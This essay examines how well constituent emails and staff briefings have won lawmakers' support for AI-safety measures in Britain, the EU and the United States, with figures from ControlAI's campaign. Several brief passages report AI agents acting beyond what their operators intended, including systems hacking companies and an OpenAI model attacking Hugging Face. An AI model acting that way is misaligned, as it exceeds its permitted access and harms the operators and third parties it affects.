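Different wording is no longer a good sign of effort, because a chatbot can turn one template into a hundred emails with different tones and reasons. An office can only guess how much of its mail is written this way. Messages that look different are also harder to handle in batches, so each takes longer to read and answer. An MP with four staff will struggle to keep up sooner than a member of Congress, who has more.

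If an aide gets ten thoughtful emails about a bill that took half an hour each to write, and ninety equally good ones that took a minute each with a chatbot, and can't tell them apart, the aide has little choice but to treat all hundred as if they took little effort. The ten careful writers lose the most. Offices may not have reached that point. When the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent state legislators emails written by students and by an early language model, the legislators answered both at nearly the same rate. The experiment predated the widespread use of chatbots, when few recipients would have suspected one.

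AI could also bring in people who don't write now. *The Future of Constituent Engagement* (Neblo 2025), testimony given to a House subcommittee in December, presented a survey of 1,001 American adults. Graduates were more likely to contact their member, and among people who hadn't, more than 47% said it was too difficult or took too long. If chatbots help these people write, the mail may represent the district better while each message becomes weaker evidence of how strongly its sender feels.

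The subcommittee's chair, Stephanie Bice, asked how to build a chatbot that would give constituents accurate responses, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Subcommittee Hearing on Future of Constituent Engagement* (2025). Only 21% of the people in Neblo's survey thought a chatbot on a member's website would be an effective way to engage. Neblo wanted AI to take over routine work such as tallying mail, so that staff would have more time to talk with constituents. In July 2026, Bice said in *Subcommittee Chair Bice Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing on Modernizing Public Access* that the subcommittee had secured money for a major project on constituent engagement, and that form replies were no longer good enough for people who use the latest AI tools.

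If offices start to discount well-written emails, they will probably give more weight to contact that still takes a person's time. Visits already ranked highest in the foundation's surveys, so a short email asking for a meeting may stay effective longer than a long one that tries to make the whole case.

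## What the AI campaigns have achieved in Britain, the EU and the United States

ControlAI counts both emails and meetings in its British campaign, which offers a rare chance to compare them. Its chief executive, Andrea Miotti (2026), reported that between December 2024 and January 2026 more than 30,000 people in Britain and the United States used its tools to send over 160,000 messages to their legislators. More than 110 British lawmakers had signed its campaign statement by the end of that period, and 125 had signed by 5 May 2026.

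The 110 supporters signed in Britain, where ControlAI's subscribers had sent only a little over 10,000 emails by May 2026. Around 150,000 of the 160,000 messages must therefore have gone to Congress, so the full total should not be credited with winning those supporters.

### What 10,000 British emails achieved

The fullest assessment of the campaign is by lgonza and a co-author, who belong to the Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded and that works with ControlAI. ControlAI also commented on their draft and supplied much of the data. The two authors disclose all of this, and conclude that giving ControlAI more money would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They estimate that the British emails led directly to about 5 to 10 signatures, which is more believable than their praise because it is so modest.

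Emails yielded one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 sent, while briefings by ControlAI's staff yielded about one for every two meetings. Of the politicians they briefed who hadn't already signed, about 48.5% then did so.

Emails look less wasteful when measured by the time they take. ControlAI's tool takes less than a minute to use, so 1,000 to 2,000 emails take up at most 17 to 33 hours of citizens' time. About three staff spent sixteen months on British parliamentarians, or roughly eight working days per signature. The email figure leaves out the effort of finding subscribers, and the staff figure includes work on debates and amendments. Even so, a minute spent on an email seems a reasonable use of a supporter's time.

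ControlAI's mailing list is too small for emails to win many signatures, though. About a quarter of its 200,000 subscribers live in Britain, or about 50,000 people, which is 77 in each of the 650 constituencies. If 3.4% answered an appeal, the share of People's Vote supporters who did in 2019, they would send 1,700 emails, fewer than three per MP on average. That would be enough for one or two signatures.

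These results are also much weaker than the New Hampshire experiment would suggest, where three emails per legislator seemed to raise support for smoke-free workplaces by 20 percentage points. ControlAI's supporters sent an average of 15 emails per MP, and even 10 signatures would be only 1.5% of the House of Commons. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because signing a statement about human extinction is a bigger step than voting for smoke-free workplaces, and ControlAI had no control group. Still, campaigners shouldn't plan on a 20-point gain.

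The emails look more effective when only MPs are counted. Of the 125 signatories, 32 sit in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures, and the other 93 are split almost equally between the Commons and the House of Lords. Peers have no constituents, so a tool that matches people to their legislators by postcode does little to reach them. If all the signatures credited to emails came from MPs, emails won over between 11% and 22% of the about 46 MPs who signed.

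### Did the emails make briefings easier?

Emails may also have helped indirectly. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recalls that steady briefing won the first 40 to 50 supporters. After that, supporters began introducing colleagues, and a growing number of emails from constituents made the issue more prominent for MPs.

British emails increased at about the same time as the briefings became more successful. By May 2025, García Martínez was winning over more than one in three of the lawmakers she met. Her rate over the whole campaign was nearly one in two, so roughly six in ten of the later briefings must have succeeded, unless many lawmakers from the early meetings signed late. Most of the growth in emails came in the second half of 2025.

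But much else changed over the same months. García Martínez had refined her explanation, and could show hesitant MPs a list of colleagues who had already signed. She also says that sexualised deepfakes led some parliamentarians to doubt that existing law was adequate. ControlAI could learn more by checking whether briefings succeeded more often with MPs whose constituents had written a lot. Its work in Canada suggests that briefings can work without much mail. One staff member met about 100 lawmakers there in nine months, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed. ControlAI has published message totals only for Britain and the United States.

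### How the campaign compares with others

lgonza and the co-author compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and calculate that it recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year. The People's Pledge, which campaigned from 2011 for a referendum on EU membership, recruited 87. Zero Hour, which has sought support for a climate and nature bill since 2020, managed about 45.

The comparison makes ControlAI look better than it should. It counts from December 2024, although García Martínez dates the first briefings to September, and it includes members of the devolved legislatures, whom the other two totals leave out. Counting only MPs and starting from September 2024, ControlAI recruited about 28 a year. The People's Pledge figure of 87 was all MPs, and Zero Hour's 192 MPs come to about 35 a year. ControlAI did have a harder subject. The assessors could find only one sitting legislator anywhere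 who had signed a statement on AI extinction risk before ControlAI began, while Zero Hour started after Parliament had declared a climate emergency.

For anyone deciding whether to write to an MP, the most interesting comparison is with the Big Ask, a Friends of the Earth campaign for a climate law that began in 2005. It got around 200,000 people to write to their MPs, and 412 MPs signed a parliamentary motion, a gesture that requires very little of an MP. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the launch, and it became law in 2008.

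The Big Ask drew about 300 writers per constituency, compared with ControlAI's 15 emails. It gained one signature for every 485 writers, a better rate than ControlAI's. But more than 100 organisations backed the campaign, and most politicians already accepted that climate change was a problem, so the result wasn't due to the writers alone. The Big Ask shows that a mass letter-writing campaign can end in a law, though AI campaigns in Britain haven't yet come close to its volume.

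### From signatures to a bill

ControlAI's supporters in Parliament have proposed legislation as well as signing a statement. In March 2026, Alex Sobel and a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment, which ControlAI helped to draft, would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI also drew up the bill to ban superintelligence that Sobel introduced on 8 September, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

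Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers sent Burnham their letter supporting the bill. The signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, Stan reported. They also wanted Burnham to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. That refusal probably matters more than the signatures, because Parliament gives backbenchers' bills so little time that they rarely become law.

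It also exposes a weakness in writing to MPs. Ministers decide the government's position, and they hear mostly from industry. lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. In the department responsible for AI, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Both writers acknowledge that the comparison with ControlAI isn't like for like, because the group concentrates on backbenchers. It has also briefed the prime minister's office. Some of the industry's meetings may have been about investment or public services rather than safety rules. But even if every backbencher received a hundred emails, ministers would still have most of their conversations about AI with companies.

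The government's position has become less fixed since then. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree how far its rules should go. On 30 November, Burnham told MPs that it was time for "a new conversation about AI". According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he said the reason was a letter that had arrived the day before from the government's own AI Security Institute. The institute warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development.

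Other politicians gave similar reasons. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026), the AI minister, told Parliament about several incidents over the summer in which AI agents had done things their operators never intended. Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, led the first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI on 19 November. Beforehand, he mentioned systems that had hacked companies and an engineer who had recently left Anthropic with a warning about existential risk, as Davies (2026) reported in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*. The engineer was probably Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September. Politicians may prefer to cite experts even when voters have influenced them, so their silence about emails doesn't prove that the emails did nothing. But anyone crediting the emails has to explain why these events wouldn't have been enough without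 them.

### What MPs repeat in debates

Legislators thank campaign staff in public more readily than they thank letter-writers. When Lord Hunt asked the government about an international moratorium in January 2026, he began by thanking ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Iqbal Mohamed, who opened a debate on AI safety in December 2025, thanked two people from PauseAI for helping to prepare it and urged other MPs to read the group's briefing.

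Constituents also influenced that December debate, though on other subjects. Jim Shannon, who admitted to knowing very little about AI, spoke about scam messages because people come to his office every day to ask whether a message is genuine. Julie Minns raised the risk of AI mistranslating sign language, which deaf people had brought to her attention (both from the transcript on Parallel Parliament, 2025). An MP can explain either problem in a few sentences and attribute it to real people, whereas a letter about superintelligence rarely provides anything so easy to use.

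Sarah Russell came closer to the campaigns' message. She noticed ControlAI's staff in the public gallery and said that nobody fully understands AI models and that you "do not have to be a catastrophist or conspiracy theorist to be worried". Some MPs evidently want to voice the concern without sounding extreme, and a letter that lets them do so may be more useful than one that emphasises extinction. However, 125 lawmakers have signed a statement containing the word "extinction", even though MPs and staff warned ControlAI early on that nobody would.

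### Writing to the right people in the EU

Campaigners in the European Union first have to work out who can still change the text of a law. The Commission proposes the law, then the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each adopt a position. A few negotiators from each side settle the differences in trilogues, closed meetings that the Commission also attends. In the talks on the EU's AI Act, two lead MEPs negotiated for Parliament alongside colleagues from the other political groups, and Spain represented the governments. Most MEPs didn't take part in the talks and in practice could only accept or reject the result.

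In November 2023 the talks stalled over foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Parliament wanted binding rules, while France, Germany and Italy wanted companies to follow codes of conduct instead. AI companies in France and Germany had lobbied their governments against strict rules. To approve a law, the Council normally needs the support of 55% of member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. The three countries together have nearly half the population, so they needed only one more government to block a deal.

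Parliament had already voted for binding rules in June, but the French, German and Italian governments were still resisting them. At that point, there was more reason to email a minister or national legislator in one of those countries than to ask an MEP to support the rules. Writing to Parliament's negotiators still made some sense, because they might have traded the rules for something else they wanted, such as tighter limits on facial recognition. The deal in December kept binding rules, with extra duties for the most capable models.

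No AI campaign seems to have published a count of messages sent during those talks, or evidence that the messages affected the outcome. The same is true of the 2026 talks on the AI omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act that the Commission proposed in November 2025. One of its main aims was to delay the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Someone who wanted to influence the talks needed to write specifically about the delay, rather than about extinction in general, to both their own government and the MEPs leading on the proposal.

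Campaign mail also works differently in the European Parliament because many MEPs represent a whole country. A voter in Leipzig has 96 MEPs, so "write to your representative" doesn't identify anyone, and none of the 96 has much reason to treat that voter as their own. Mass messages to Parliament's president usually get a standard answer from a citizens' enquiries unit. In 2013 the Swedish MEP Christian Engström complained that Parliament had begun filtering out citizens' emails about a proposed ban on pornography, after other members objected to the volume. Citizens can avoid most of these problems by writing to a few MEPs who work on the law, in those MEPs' own languages, about a specific article of it.

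### The 2025 fight over American state laws

The most impressive vote American campaigners can cite came in July 2025, when the Senate removed the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. The House of Representatives had included the ban in the bill, and before the Senate vote, campaigns had urged people to write to Congress and call their senators.

Such a lopsided vote is weak evidence of whose minds the callers changed, because even Ted Cruz, the ban's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail. The ban collapsed after Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, abandoned a compromise she had negotiated with Cruz. By then 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had also objected, and Republican senators would find governors of their own party hard to ignore.

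The calls may well have helped, because they concerned one provision shortly before a vote and senators could agree without defying their own states. They also took very little effort. But the victory was incomplete, because in December President Trump signed an executive order directing the federal government to challenge state AI laws.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

ControlAI's roughly 150,000 messages to Congress average about five per office per week when spread over 535 members and about 60 weeks. That is about half a percent of the 1,000 or so weekly contacts that House offices typically reported to Abernathy. An office would hardly notice messages arriving at such a steady rate.

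The available numbers show little popular support for the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, one of several open letters for the bill, had 271 signatures, fewer than one per congressional district, against a target of 500. The letter makes a better argument than most templates. It concedes that people disagree about what counts as superintelligence, then points out that laws often regulate categories whose limits need expert interpretation.

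Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Critics can argue that this already covers some existing models, and a legislator's staff are likely to raise that objection. The definition matters a great deal because people who break the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

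The bill's supporters include employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Cappelletti, but Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) noted that people in both industry and government were already calling for a pause when Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill. Earlier that month, the Republican senator Josh Hawley had sent OpenAI 16 questions about its model's attack on the technology company Hugging Face, IAPP reported. ControlAI had also briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 offices. The bill can't be credited to constituents' mail alone, because company insiders and campaign staff were also pushing for action and the news added to the pressure.

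A legislator who signs a statement about AI risk may not support regulation. Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, was the only sitting legislator who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. A year later, as co-chair of a House task force on AI, Lieu was unconvinced that Congress needed to crack down on advanced models. Lieu said that being scared wasn't enough, because a law would need a specific threat to prevent. The task force's Republican chair, Jay Obernolte, who had spent months talking with IBM and its allies, said that more lawmakers were openly doubting the danger. Constituents can now answer Lieu better by citing the incidents of 2026, and a message that describes one of them will probably be more effective than another list of famous signatories.

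Co-sponsors are a better measure of support than general expressions of concern, because Congress publishes their names and the dates they joined. A campaign could compare those dates with its own records of who wrote to whom. It would have to do so soon, because any bill that hasn't passed expires when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Supporters would then need new commitments from sponsors, and would have to update the bill number in every template that cites H.R. 10538 or S. 5493.
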